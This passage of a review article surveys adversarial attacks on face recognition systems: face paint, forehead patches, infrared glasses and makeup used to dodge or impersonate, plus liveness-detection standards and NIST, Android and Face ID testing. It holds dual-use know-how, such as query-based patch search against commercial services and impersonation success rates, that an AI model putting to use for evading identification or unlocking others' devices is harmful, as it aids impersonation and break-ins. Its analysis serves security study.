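| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| IResNet50 | 31.0% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| TransFace | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| Average of all ten models | 26.2% | 80.2% |

On real faces, accuracy averaged 99.5% without paint and 94.9% with a random pattern. The optimised pattern made about 20% of comparisons fail, 15 percentage points more than the random pattern. Results on the generated images correctly showed which pattern would work best but greatly overestimated its effect. For IResNet100, they suggested that the pattern would defeat recognition almost completely, but on real faces the pattern failed 95% of the time.

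Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the paint lowered the similarity scores of real faces, but often not enough to prevent a match. Their photos were sharp and evenly lit, and they photographed each person on a single day, so the unpainted faces scored well above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, a pattern that lowers every score by 0.20 fails if the person starts at 0.70 but works if a poor photo has already reduced the score to 0.55. The team therefore expects the paint to work better in searches of very large databases, where it is harder to tell people apart.

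Several volunteers also said they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing the paint. The researchers suggest that Apple uses a strict threshold, which would make dodging easier. But Face ID relies on infrared light, and the paint may have affected it for reasons unrelated to the computed pattern.

The tests of personal makeup and a universal pattern differ too much to show that personal makeup works far better. ArcFace recognised Guetta and colleagues' participants in only 1.22% of frames when they wore personal makeup, but those frames came from video of people walking past cameras, where recognition failed half the time even without makeup. The test of the universal pattern used good photos of people posing.

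### A patch on the forehead

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes GaP (Gaussian Patch), a grey pattern printed and worn on the forehead. The attack doesn't use gradients. The program starts with a blank patch, tries 32 random soft-edged blobs, and keeps the one that most reduces the similarity score returned by ArcFace. It then repeats this, occasionally starting again from a blank patch. The patch is symmetrical, so the program only has to design half of it.

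The search takes roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries. The paper gives ten queries a second as the default limit for paying customers of Microsoft's face recognition service. At that rate, 10,000 queries would take about 17 minutes.

The team compared the patch to a rectangle that had no computed pattern and to a piece of another person's forehead. The table shows how often each one lowered the similarity score below the threshold in digital photos from LFW, a public collection of faces.

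| Patch | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% |

The optimisation clearly matters against ArcFace. Against FaceNet, a stranger's forehead already works more than two thirds of the time, so GaP's 86.4% success rate there is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. FaceNet was also the easiest model to fool in Borsukiewicz and colleagues' tests with painted faces.

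Ten people then wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera, and the software searched for them in databases that included ten photos of each. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the light and the database, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. In some of the published frames, strangers' photos scored higher than the wearer's own.

Kaznacheev and colleagues report no results for the same people without the patch, so the patch's share of the errors is unknown. Printing and wearing a pattern normally weakens an attack, yet FaceNet's error rate was higher in the videos than in the digital photos. Some of its errors may have come from the videos themselves. In Guetta and colleagues' corridor, ArcFace failed in more than half the frames even when people wore no makeup.

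### Infrared lights and lenses

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. In 2018, Zhe Zhou and colleagues used this to build an inconspicuous disguise, a cap with small infrared lamps under the peak that cast spots of light on the wearer's face. They computed the spots as an adversarial perturbation. The security expert Bruce Schneier drew attention to the work in *Fooling Face Recognition with Infrared Light* (2018). Japan's National Institute of Informatics had already built glasses that used near-infrared light to stop cameras from finding a face, according to Popular Science's *New Japanese Glasses Block Facial Recognition*.

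Infrared lamps can prevent a match only if enough of their light reaches the camera's sensor. Many cameras filter out infrared during the day, and sunlight can overpower a small lamp. Petrelli and colleagues tested glasses with infrared lamps, which failed in daylight with one of their cameras.

The glasses now on sale use lenses that reflect infrared light instead of lamps. Zenni Optical, one of the makers, says its lenses will "help disrupt unwanted tracking". The effect depends on how the camera lights the face. Face ID projects more than 30,000 infrared dots onto a face and measures its shape from the reflection. Techlicious reports that Zenni's lenses block about 80% of infrared light. Light from the phone passes through the lens twice, on the way to the eye and back, so only about 4% would return (0.2 × 0.2). The eyes therefore appear as two dark patches in the phone's image.

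An ordinary camera can still record the wearer's eyes, because it uses visible light, which a clear lens has to let through for the wearer to see. The rest of the face is uncovered. Software that matches ordinary photos and daytime surveillance video doesn't use infrared, although Techlicious says that most face recognition does.

Reports in 2026 that anti-recognition glasses failed are based on a test by IPVM. All five camera systems in the test matched the wearer, according to CaraComp's *Anti Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026). CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Blocking Glasses* (2026) also reports that the glasses did no better than $25 sunglasses, but that matches fell by about 90% under infrared light.

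The first of these articles contradicts itself about Face ID, saying both that it recognised the wearer and that the glasses can block it. 404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* describes a separate test in which reporters wearing Zenni's glasses could not unlock an iPhone with Face ID, but it warns that an ordinary daylight photo would probably still produce a match. The glasses therefore interfere mainly with Face ID, which people choose to use on their own phones, and with some cameras at night.

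Both tests covered particular products and software versions. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that anti-recognition clothing is mostly "security theater". He argues that nobody should trust it without serious testing, and that even a tested design may stop working when the software changes, with no way for the wearer to notice.

### Privacy and security

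Supporters of dodging argue that people in public places have no other way to refuse face recognition. As Petrelli and colleagues point out, the operator controls the recording, its analysis and its storage, and people may not even know that the system is running. Police plan to install permanent face recognition cameras on Oxford Street, one of London's main shopping streets. *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) cites a poll in which about 60% of respondents saw the technology as a step towards a "surveillance society". Some systems also misidentify Black and Asian people more often than white people.

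Borsukiewicz and colleagues have lawful protests in mind, where people may have good reason to stay anonymous. They want to make mass surveillance more expensive, but don't promise complete anonymity. For some wearers, the technical effect is secondary. Schneier quotes the view that such fashion is "a visible sign of resistance", whether or not it works.

The security concern is that these methods can hide the people a watchlist is meant to find. Guetta and colleagues describe their participants as blacklisted people passing through a place such as an airport, and treat a missed match as a security failure. Police also use face recognition to identify suspects and look for missing people. On this view, a method that hides protesters works equally well for wanted people, and the operator can't tell which of them the system missed.

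Borsukiewicz and colleagues reply that criminals gain little from face paint because covering the face is simpler and works better. This is convincing for bold stripes, which any guard would notice, but much less so for ordinary-looking makeup, whose advantage is that it works where a covered face would attract attention. The two sides also have different systems in mind. Dodging protects privacy most where cameras scan everyone who passes, and it harms security most at a checkpoint that compares faces with a short list of dangerous people.

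Dodging can also harm someone uninvolved, because software that fails to recognise one person may name another instead. In Petrelli and colleagues' study, the software mistook white participants for one particular bearded man 55 times in recordings without disguises, and about 950 times in recordings with disguises or switched-off versions of them. The second group had ten times as many recordings, so about 550 errors would have been expected at the original rate. The remaining 400 suggest that the disguises made the software more likely to misidentify people as him.

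## Makeup and accessories that produce a false match

When a disguise makes face recognition software name the wrong person, the wearer usually can't choose whose name comes up. But unlocking a stranger's phone, or passing a gate as a particular employee, requires a match to that specific person. Researchers have attempted such impersonation with printed glasses, stickers, eye shadow and full makeup. Many report high success rates, but most of these rates come from edited photos, and the rates depend heavily on who is impersonating whom.

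### Why impersonation is harder than dodging

Take a person who scores 0.70 against their own record and 0.10 against a stranger's, with a match threshold of 0.40. Suppose a disguise pushes the person's face embedding x in a direction r. If both have length 1 and a is the strength of the push, the new embedding is

x′ = (x + a · r) / ‖x + a · r‖.

An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so a random direction is almost at right angles to any given record. A random push therefore adds almost nothing to either score, while the division shrinks both. With a = 1.5, the person's own score falls from 0.70 to about 0.39, just below the threshold, and the stranger's falls from 0.10 to about 0.06. The random disguise prevents a match with the person's own record but does not bring the person any closer to matching the stranger's.

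A push directly towards the stranger's record would reach the threshold at a strength of only about 0.33. Impersonation therefore depends more on the direction of the change than on its size, and glasses or makeup can move an embedding only in some directions.

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues added randomly coloured glasses to photos and sent the photos to Face++, a commercial face recognition service. Several of them dodged recognition immediately, but impersonation required a systematic search.

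### Who impersonates whom

Impersonation is easier between people whom the software already rates as similar. In *ImU*, An, Yao and colleagues (2023) edited photos of 12 attackers so that the attackers appeared to be wearing makeup. They tested the photos on recognisers that pick one name from a list of about 2,600 to 10,600 people. In the main tests, the targets were the 20 people whom the recogniser ranked closest to each attacker, because natural-looking changes might not be enough to produce a match with less similar people. They also tested wider sets of targets.

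| Targets | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| The 20 people ranked closest to the attacker | Close to 100% with full knowledge of the model |
| The closest fifth of the list | About 90% |
| Everyone on the list | 44% |

Success also varied with skin colour. Dark-skinned attackers succeeded 98% of the time against random dark-skinned targets, but 54% against light-skinned ones. Only about 5% of the people in that recogniser's training photos have dark skin, which An and colleagues say is why dark-skinned targets ranked high for dark-skinned attackers. Light-skinned attackers succeeded 59% of the time against dark-skinned targets and 63% against light-skinned ones.

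An intruder may only need to match any one of the enrolled people. If the intruder had an independent 2% chance against each of 50 people, the chance of matching at least one would be 64%. *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) reports that such break-ins succeeded more often when somebody in the database shared the attacker's gender and ethnicity. Two attackers also succeeded with disguises applied to their real faces, one with painted scars and a moustache and the other with makeup. The researchers had copied these designs from computer-generated faces that had already produced a match, so the two cases don't show how often a new design would succeed.

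### Printed glasses

Wei and colleagues credit Sharif and colleagues' printed eyeglass frames with setting the pattern for later physical attacks on face recognition. To impersonate person l, the program lowered

−log P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the recogniser assigns to that person, while keeping the pattern smooth and printable. Raising P(l) from 0.01 to 0.90 reduces this loss from 4.6 to 0.1. For dodging, the program used the wearer's own probability and pushed the loss up instead.

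The attack was white-box. Three of the researchers wore the frames in a windowless room, at a fixed distance from the camera, with a neutral expression and slight changes of pose. The team took 30 to 50 photos for each attack. One recogniser could identify 10 people and the other 143, including the attackers, and the team picked the targets at random. In the last column of the table, a photo counts only if the target's probability also exceeded a threshold of 0.85 for the smaller recogniser or 0.90 for the larger one.

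| Attacker | Target | People known to the recogniser | Named as target | Named above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 10 | 88% | 48% |
| South Asian woman, 24 | Male colleague, 24 | 10 | 88% | 75% |
| Middle Eastern man, 24 | Clive Owen | 10 | 16% | 0% |
| White man, 41 | John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| South Asian woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 143 | 16% | 0% |
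| Middle Eastern man, 24 | Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

The same three people dodged recognition in 80% to 100% of photos. Impersonation ranged from complete success to complete failure, with no obvious pattern by age or sex among the pairs. The team argued that a success rate of one in six might be enough for a door that allows unlimited attempts. At that rate, five independent attempts would succeed 58% of the time, but only if the door didn't apply the threshold, since none of those photos passed it.

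These recognisers also chose from a short list of names. Against a recogniser that could identify 2,622 people, the attack on edited photos succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 100% against the two smaller ones. The team suggested that when the list is long, other people's faces may lie between the attacker's and the target's. An and colleagues later printed such glasses to attack a recogniser with a similarly long list, but it matched none of the photos in their paper to the target.

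Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, used a neural network trained on pictures of real glasses to design frames that were more reliable and less conspicuous. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020), by other researchers, reports that these frames worked in digital images but failed when ten volunteers tried to pass as three randomly chosen people. The paper attributes the failure to the frames' small area and the larger training sets of newer recognisers.

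The paper's own attack, which used stickers on the face, did better than the glasses. But the stickers' success rate was 50% lower on average in physical tests than on digital images, and attackers who looked straight at the camera could hardly fool ArcFace.

### Hats and 3D-printed surfaces

AdvHat, which Komkov and Petiushko introduced in 2019, moves the pattern to a paper sticker on a hat. The method optimises the pattern against ArcFace while simulating how the sticker bends around the head. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes the attack as easy to reproduce. Other researchers later adapted it for impersonation and used it as a baseline for makeup attacks.

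AT3D (2023) uses a 3D-printed patch with a computed shape and texture. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) explains that adjusting every point on the patch's surface separately takes a lot of computing and limits transfer to other recognisers. AT3D instead adjusts the settings of a standard 3D face model, such as identity, expression and texture. A surface with 10,000 points has 30,000 coordinates, whereas a face model may need only a few hundred numbers. With fewer numbers to adjust, the search is less likely to produce patterns that fool only one recogniser. Unlike a flat sticker, the patch also has real depth, which may affect liveness checks after a match.

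Attackers can also use items that people have ordinary reasons to wear. Wei and colleagues describe patterned face masks and medical bandages designed for impersonation. Another method projects a pattern of light onto the face, which needs careful aim but no object on the skin.

### Adv-Makeup

*Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed to look like ordinary eye shadow. One neural network adds the eye shadow to a photo, and a second compares the result with photos of real makeup. Training the two against each other makes the eye shadow more realistic. Pasting it onto the face could leave a visible edge, so the program also penalises abrupt changes at the border and differences in style from the rest of the face.

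To produce a match, the program minimises

1 − S(F(t), F(x′)),

where F gives the face embedding, S is cosine similarity, t is a photo of the target and x′ is the face with eye shadow. A design computed on one recogniser may exploit a peculiarity that others don't share. The team therefore trained on three. In each round, the program uses two of them to calculate a trial change, then checks how well the changed eye shadow works on the third. It takes both results into account when it updates the design. The team then tested the finished eye shadow on a fourth recogniser that had played no part in training.

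The digital tests used 1,000 pairs of people from LFW's web photos and 1,000 pairs from a collection of high-quality makeup photos. The threshold was set for a false match rate of 1%. The table averages the success rates over four recognisers, each used in turn as the unknown target.

| Attack | Web photos | Makeup photos |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frames | 7.6% | 21.4% |
| AdvHat | 10.6% | 24.0% |
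| Adv-Makeup without the check on a third model | 11.4% | 43.0% |
| Adv-Makeup | 13.2% | 44.8% |

The choice of photos mattered more than the choice of attack. Adv-Makeup succeeded more than three times as often with the makeup photos as with the web photos. The check on a third model added less than two percentage points on average, so it explains little of Adv-Makeup's lead over the hat and glasses.

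For the physical trial, the team printed the eye shadow as temporary tattoos and stuck them around the eyes of 20 people, balanced by age and gender. They tested photos of the wearers on Face++ and a Microsoft service, with 20 randomly chosen targets. Adv-Makeup did better than the glasses and the hat sticker, but Yin and colleagues report the results only as curves that vary with the threshold, not as a single success rate. The trial is good evidence that the design can still work after it is printed and worn on a face. It doesn't show that someone could get the same result by applying makeup with a brush, because a tattoo reproduces the computed pattern much more exactly.

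Yin and colleagues call the makeup imperceptible based on example pictures, but they did not test whether observers noticed it. An and colleagues disagree and say the altered area visibly differs from the rest of the face.

### Computed makeup applied by hand

Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Adversarial Examples Involving Makeup Application*, computed makeup for the whole face and had a person apply it. To allow for errors by hand, the program blurred the makeup during optimisation, which kept the design from depending on sharp boundaries. The attack was white-box, against a recogniser that knew eight colleagues from the laboratory. The team filmed the attacker and calculated, for each colleague i,

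P(i) = frames labelled as person i / all frames.

In the untargeted attack, the recogniser never identified the attacker correctly, and it misidentified him as one particular colleague in 34% of frames. The results for impersonation are unclear. The text gives success rates of 84% and 96% for two versions of the recogniser, but according to a caption, these figures are how often it correctly identified the attacker. The caption is probably right, because according to the text, the second version still recognises the attacker from different angles. The pictures also mark some of the physical impersonation attempts as failures. Lin and colleagues' experiment is therefore much better evidence for dodging with hand-applied makeup than for impersonation.

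*ImU* tackles another difficulty, which is that the same makeup has to work from several angles. An and colleagues used StyleGAN, a network that generates a face from a list of numbers. They found the numbers that reproduce each of several photos of the attacker, then searched for one change d to add to all the lists, so that every resulting face matched the target. Without any constraint, the results didn't look like natural human faces, and penalising the total size of the change still allowed oddities such as a green face. The team therefore limited each part of the change to a multiple of its normal spread:

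|d(i)| ≤ c · σ(i).

If one number typically varies by 100 and another by 1, the first may change a hundred times as much. A penalty on the total size of the changes treats both alike, although a change of 10 is minor for the first and extreme for the second.

Cosmetology students copied the generated makeup design onto an attacker's face, compared new photos with the design, and corrected the differences. In four photos from different angles, a recogniser that could identify more than 2,600 people identified the attacker as a chosen actor, with probabilities of 0.83 to 0.99. It gave about 40% of genuine photos of the actor a probability below 0.59. With a different makeup design, it identified the same attacker as an actress, with probabilities of 0.62 to 0.73.

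The team also trained a recogniser on the commercial service Clarifai with photos of eight people. In two examples, photos of the attackers wearing makeup scored above 0.9 for the target, while photos of their bare faces had mostly scored below 0.04. But a recogniser that knows only eight people is an easy test for the attack, and several photos of one face with the same makeup are not independent trials. The physical results show that hand-applied makeup can produce a false match to a chosen person, but they include no overall success rate to compare with the digital results.

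### Makeup by skilled artists

A makeup artist can also produce a false match by making one person look like another, without computing anything. *Spoofing Faces Using Makeup* (2017) introduced a set of pictures from YouTube videos in which people made themselves up as celebrities. Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020), in *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*, used a commercial recogniser to compare these pictures with photos of the celebrities. They concluded that makeup must imitate the shape of the target's face as well as its colouring, and that copying a makeup style alone rarely works.

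Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues (2021), in *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited*, repeated the test with 54 pictures of makeup by artists who seemed highly skilled. The table shows how often the made-up faces matched their targets at different thresholds.

| False match rate | 2017 collection, commercial system | Skilled artists, ArcFace | Skilled artists, commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
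| 1% | 17.1% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| 0.1% | 6.3% | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| 0.01% | 2.1% | 37.3% | 53.7% |
| 0.001% | 0% | 9.8% | 20.4% |

The same pictures could give a success rate of 90% or 10%, depending on the threshold. Frontex, the European border agency, recommends a false match rate of 0.1% for several uses. At the threshold for that rate, the skilled artists matched their targets more than ten times as often as the people in the 2017 collection.

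The two collections gave different results on whether the artist has to resemble the target beforehand. *Spoofing Faces Using Makeup* found that both people's appearance affected success. Drozdowski and colleagues found no clear effect, and some of their artists matched people of another sex or a very different age, so skill may compensate for a poor starting resemblance.

The high rates probably overstate how often an artist could succeed on demand. Artists tend to post their best work, choose targets that suit them, and control the lighting and pose. The researchers then kept only sharp, front-facing pictures. The 54 pictures may also come from very few artists, since the collection has only seven photos of artists without makeup. Nobody stood in front of the recogniser's camera, although Drozdowski and colleagues mention an earlier live case in which a woman used makeup to pass as a man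 at a 2013 competition.

An attacker who can hire such an artist may not need an adversarial example. The artist needs a photo of the target but no surrogate model or queries to the recogniser. At a false match rate of 1%, the artists succeeded about 90% of the time, while Adv-Makeup averaged 13% to 45% in edited photos. The tests used different people and pictures, so they don't measure the size of the advantage, but they give little reason to think that computed eye shadow would do better. A strong resemblance should also help if a guard compares the attacker with the target's passport photo.

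Computed makeup would be more useful to someone who must stay recognizable to the people around them, such as an employee among colleagues. When An and colleagues showed people a generated face and asked whether it was the attacker or the target, everyone chose the attacker. An attacker might also combine the approaches by having an artist apply a computed design, much as the cosmetology students did.

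### Makeup that exists only in images

Many recent makeup methods add the makeup digitally, not to a real face. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) describes one that edits photos with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For each pair of attacker and target, the program trains a small addition to the generator, uses it to alter the face, and blends the result back into the original photo.

At a threshold set for a 1% false match rate, Adv-TGD succeeded 85.9% of the time on average against four recognisers that were not used to compute the edits. Earlier image-only methods such as CLIP2Protect, DiffAM and DiffAIM averaged 61% to 83% in the same comparison. Each of the two photo collections had 1,000 attackers but only five targets, so a few easily matched targets could have raised the average. Unaltered photos already matched the target 4.3% of the time on average, and 13.6% of the time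 for one recogniser and collection, so the threshold was less strict on these photos than the nominal 1%.

Several of these methods are meant to protect photos that people post online, and editing the file is enough for that. Results from edited files don't show what would happen with a person at a door. Adv-TGD changes the jawline, the shape of the eyes and the texture of the skin. Makeup can shade a jaw to look narrower from the front, but it can't move the jaw, and the illusion may fail when the head turns. Ahmadieh and Karimian also tested Face++, but they used edited files there too, not a real face.

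To support a claim that adversarial makeup works physically, researchers would have to limit the edits to what cosmetics can do, then have people wear the designs in front of a camera in different poses and lighting. They would need to choose the attackers and targets before seeing any scores, and count every attempt, including those where the makeup went wrong. They would also need to test the same people with bare faces and with ordinary makeup, since some would match the target anyway, and use a match threshold that a real system might use. Generated images cannot replace such a trial. The face paint that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested for dodging prevented far fewer matches on real faces than the results on generated images had suggested.

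## Checking that a live face is present

A match alone shouldn't open a door, because a good photo of an authorised person can match as well as the person does. According to *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, the British consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and fooled 133 of them, or 64%, with a printed photo. The share rose from 53% in 2023 to 72% in 2024. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports that a photo also unlocked 69% of the phones still on sale that the Consumers' Association had tested since June 2023.

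A better recogniser doesn't solve this problem. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which printed photos and images on screens usually passed as the target more than 90% of the time. The recognisers that worked best on genuine users also tended to be the easiest to attack. This makes sense because a recogniser that can match poor pictures of a person will also match a picture taken of another picture.

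A door or phone therefore needs a separate check, called presentation attack detection, that a live, undisguised person is in front of the camera. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 defines a presentation attack to cover a person's own altered features as well as objects, so it includes makeup worn to deceive the system.

### Two error rates

Part 3 of the standard, which covers testing, defines two error rates:

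attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks

bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = genuine presentations rejected as attacks / all genuine presentations

A detector gives each picture a score, and the operator chooses the score at which the system raises an alarm. A stricter setting misses fewer attacks but rejects more genuine users. At an airport gate with 10,000 honest travellers a day, a BPCER of 1% sends 100 to an officer, and one of 20% sends 2,000. A bank may accept more false alarms than an airport because a missed attack costs it more.

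The APCER covers only the liveness decision. An impersonator also has to match someone's record, so testers use the impostor attack presentation accept rate to measure how often attacks pass the whole system. Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains that the standard's 2023 revision added a measure that combines this rate with the rejection of genuine users. With the accept rate alone, a system that rejected everybody would get a perfect security score.

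### What each check measures

| Check | What it measures | What can reveal a photo or mask | Makeup on a living face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | The distance to many points on the face | A photo is flat, though a mask may have the right shape | Has the depth of a real face |
| Infrared | How the surface reflects infrared light | Paper, screens and some mask materials reflect it differently from skin | Leaves much of the skin's reflection intact, unless it is thick |
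| Texture | Fine detail in the picture | Printing dots, screen patterns or unusually smooth material | Shows skin texture if it is light |
| Movement | Blinking, changes of expression and shifts in perspective | A photo stays still, and a stiff mask moves as one piece | Moves with the face |
| Challenge-response | Whether the person follows a request, such as turning their head | A recording doesn't contain the requested movement | The wearer can follow the request |

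Masks are harder to detect than photos because they imitate a face's shape as well as its appearance. Cao, Li and colleagues write in *Flow-Attention-based Spatio-Temporal Aggregation Network for 3D Mask Detection* that most detectors based on deep learning perform poorly on 3D masks. Makeup is a more basic problem for these checks because they look for signs of a living face, which a person wearing makeup still shows.

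A detector could look for the makeup itself, but many genuine users wear makeup, and rejecting all of them would raise the BPCER. The detector would have to distinguish a disguise from ordinary cosmetics, and few public collections contain suitable examples. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) lists 12 existing collections of presentation attacks, only one of which includes makeup. An impersonator wearing makeup still has to match the target, which the impersonation experiments show is difficult.

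### Why three tries are not three independent chances

Suppose that 5% of attacks pass the liveness check and that an attacker gets three tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

The door also requires a match. If 60% of tries match, whether or not they pass the liveness check, each try has a 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% chance of opening the door. The chance over three tries is then

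1 − 0.97³ = 8.7%.

One attacker's tries are rarely independent, because the attacker usually uses the same face, mask and camera conditions each time. In the extreme case, where 5% of masks always pass the liveness check and the rest never do, three tries with one mask have the same 5% chance of success as a single try. But an attacker who changes the angle or lighting after each failure may succeed more often than if the tries were independent.

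In Fitzsimmons and Czajka's radio interference experiment, failures on different frames of the same person were clearly dependent. Under interference, the commercial recogniser VeriLook failed on every frame for 11 of the 50 people and on no frame for the other 39. The average failure rate of 22% was therefore not any individual's chance of failure on each frame.

The liveness result and the match can also depend on each other. Heavier makeup may bring a face closer to the target's while making its texture look less natural. If most tries that match fail the liveness check, the chance of passing both on a given try is below 3%.

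### NIST's evaluation

In a public comparison, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 82 such detection algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). People held up the photos or wore the masks in front of a camera, and the algorithms then analysed the stored pictures.

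The table shows the share of impersonation attacks that algorithms missed when they wrongly rejected 1% of genuine pictures. The middle column gives the best result for each type of attack, and the last column gives the results of a single algorithm, from the company ID R&D, on all of them.

| Type of attack | Best algorithm for that type | ID R&D's idrnd-001 |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, with its edges visible | 0% | 0% |
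| Photo or screen, with its edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 2% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 42% |

An algorithm that is excellent at detecting photos can miss a large share of other attacks. To miss only 1% of type 4 attacks, the best algorithm had to reject 20% of genuine pictures. Dodging, in which people hide their identity, was harder to detect. In a separate test of dodging, the best algorithm missed 62% of type 4 attacks when set to reject 1% of genuine pictures. For every type of impersonation, combining the scores of four good algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm, which suggests that the algorithms make different mistakes.

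NIST named only the attack types that several developers could detect well: photos and screens, silicone masks, and ordinary protective face masks. It withheld the others, partly to discourage developers from tuning their algorithms to them. Readers can't tell from the published results whether makeup is among the undisclosed types. The evaluation also left out depth sensors, infrared light and challenge-response, so it provides little evidence about phones that use them.

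NIST accepted algorithms for this evaluation only in January and February 2023. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page last updated in April 2025, doesn't list presentation attack detection among the evaluations that take repeated submissions. It does list detection of morphs, which are pictures blended from two people's faces, and NIST's *FATE MORPH* has results updated in January 2026. The 2023 figures for presentation attacks may therefore understate what current software can do.

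Video fed in through a virtual camera needs its own form of detection. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that NIST's revised identity guidelines now include requirements for this detection.

### Android's limits

Phone makers often advertise how rarely a stranger's face unlocks a device. The Android Developers Blog (2018) explains that these figures are a poor measure of resistance to attack, because they come from random people who aren't trying to get in. Google therefore introduced a spoof acceptance rate, which measures how often a copy of the owner's face unlocks the phone.

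Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* tells testers to enrol at least ten people and make at least ten attempts against each:

spoof acceptance rate = successful unlocks / (people enrolled × attempts per person).

Testers first search for the angle and conditions in which each kind of copy works best, then measure how often it works there. The result places the phone in one of three classes.

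| Class | Highest overall spoof acceptance rate | When the phone asks for a PIN, pattern or password | Can apps use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong) | 7% | After up to 72 hours | Yes |
| 2 (weak) | 20% | After up to 24 hours, and sooner after 4 idle hours or 3 failed attempts | Yes, with restrictions |
| 1 (convenience) | 30% | As for class 2 | No |

Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that a strong system should accept closer to 1% of attacks than 7%. The overall rate can also hide a serious weakness to one type of attack. Android allows even a class 3 phone to accept up to 40% of attacks of one type, although it strongly recommends no more than 7%. Averaging over people can similarly hide a weakness that affects only some of them. Seven successes in 100 attempts could mean that every owner's phone is slightly vulnerable, or that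 one of the ten owners has a phone that opens seven times out of ten.

These limits help explain the consumer tests. A phone that unlocks once for a photo may still meet the class 1 limit, which allows up to 30% of attacks to succeed. Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers* reports that Which? found the attack detection adequate on Samsung's Galaxy S26 but not on earlier models such as the Galaxy S25. It adds that banking apps no longer accept the weaker kind of Android face unlock, but a thief could still read the owner's messages.

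Android's face tests cover printed photos, photos and videos on screens, and 3D-printed masks, but not makeup. Android does define an "imposter acceptance rate" for people who deliberately imitate the owner, which would suit impersonation makeup, but it doesn't require a separate measurement for faces because it expects the spoof tests to give a lower bound. That reasoning is weak for makeup, since a phone could reject every photo and mask by detecting paper and plastic and still accept a living person who resembles the owner. Android also warns that its procedure doesn't address patterns and lights designed to mislead the recogniser, and that future research may show they work against depth-based systems.

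### Apple's Face ID

Face ID combines several of these checks. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, it first confirms that the user's eyes are open and looking at the device. The camera then takes depth maps and infrared pictures in a random order and projects a pattern specific to the device, which makes an earlier recording harder to reuse. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, a separate neural network defends against photos and masks.

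Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the chance that a random person can unlock someone's phone at less than 1 in 1,000,000, and says that the phone requires a passcode after five failed matches. Apple gives no comparable figure for deliberate attacks. MacRumors' *iPhone X Face ID Again Unlocked With Mask* (2017) reports that a mask unlocked an iPhone X in November 2017, even with the attention check switched on. Apple has had nine years since then to improve the system.

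In its descriptions of Face ID, Apple mentions makeup only as something the owner might wear. Face ID updates its stored data to account for "dramatic changes" in makeup use, and if it narrowly fails to recognise someone who then enters the passcode, it can add the new appearance to that data. An impersonator who doesn't know the passcode can't trigger that step. The depth map should also limit what makeup can do, since shading doesn't change the measured shape of a face. This is an inference from how Face ID works, and a trial with skilled makeup artists would be better evidence.

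### A reflection between the face and the camera

In October 2026, Fitzsimmons and Czajka described an attack based on Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion from the 19th century. A sheet of glass stands between a face and the camera. The camera records the face through the glass, together with the faint reflection of another face shown on a tablet. If the glass reflects a share R of the light, the picture is

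captured picture = (1 − R) · real face + R · reflected face.

The team estimated R at about 9%. At that value, the tablet must be about ten times as bright as the real face for both to contribute equally, so the attack is harder in strong light.

The researchers tested whether the mixed picture could get past a recogniser, a liveness detector and a morph detector. They used 100 identities, with a photo on a laptop screen in place of the attacker's live face. The table shows results for five recognisers with the match threshold set for a false match rate of 1%. It counts a video if at least one of its frames produced a false match.

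| Recogniser | Frames matched to the reflected person | Frames matched to a third person | Videos with a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0% | 0.04% | 2% |
| VGG-Face | 2.8% | 0.4% | 19% |
| AdaFace | 5.5% | 0% | 22% |
| buffalo_l | 7.3% | 0% | 27% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.5% | 81% |

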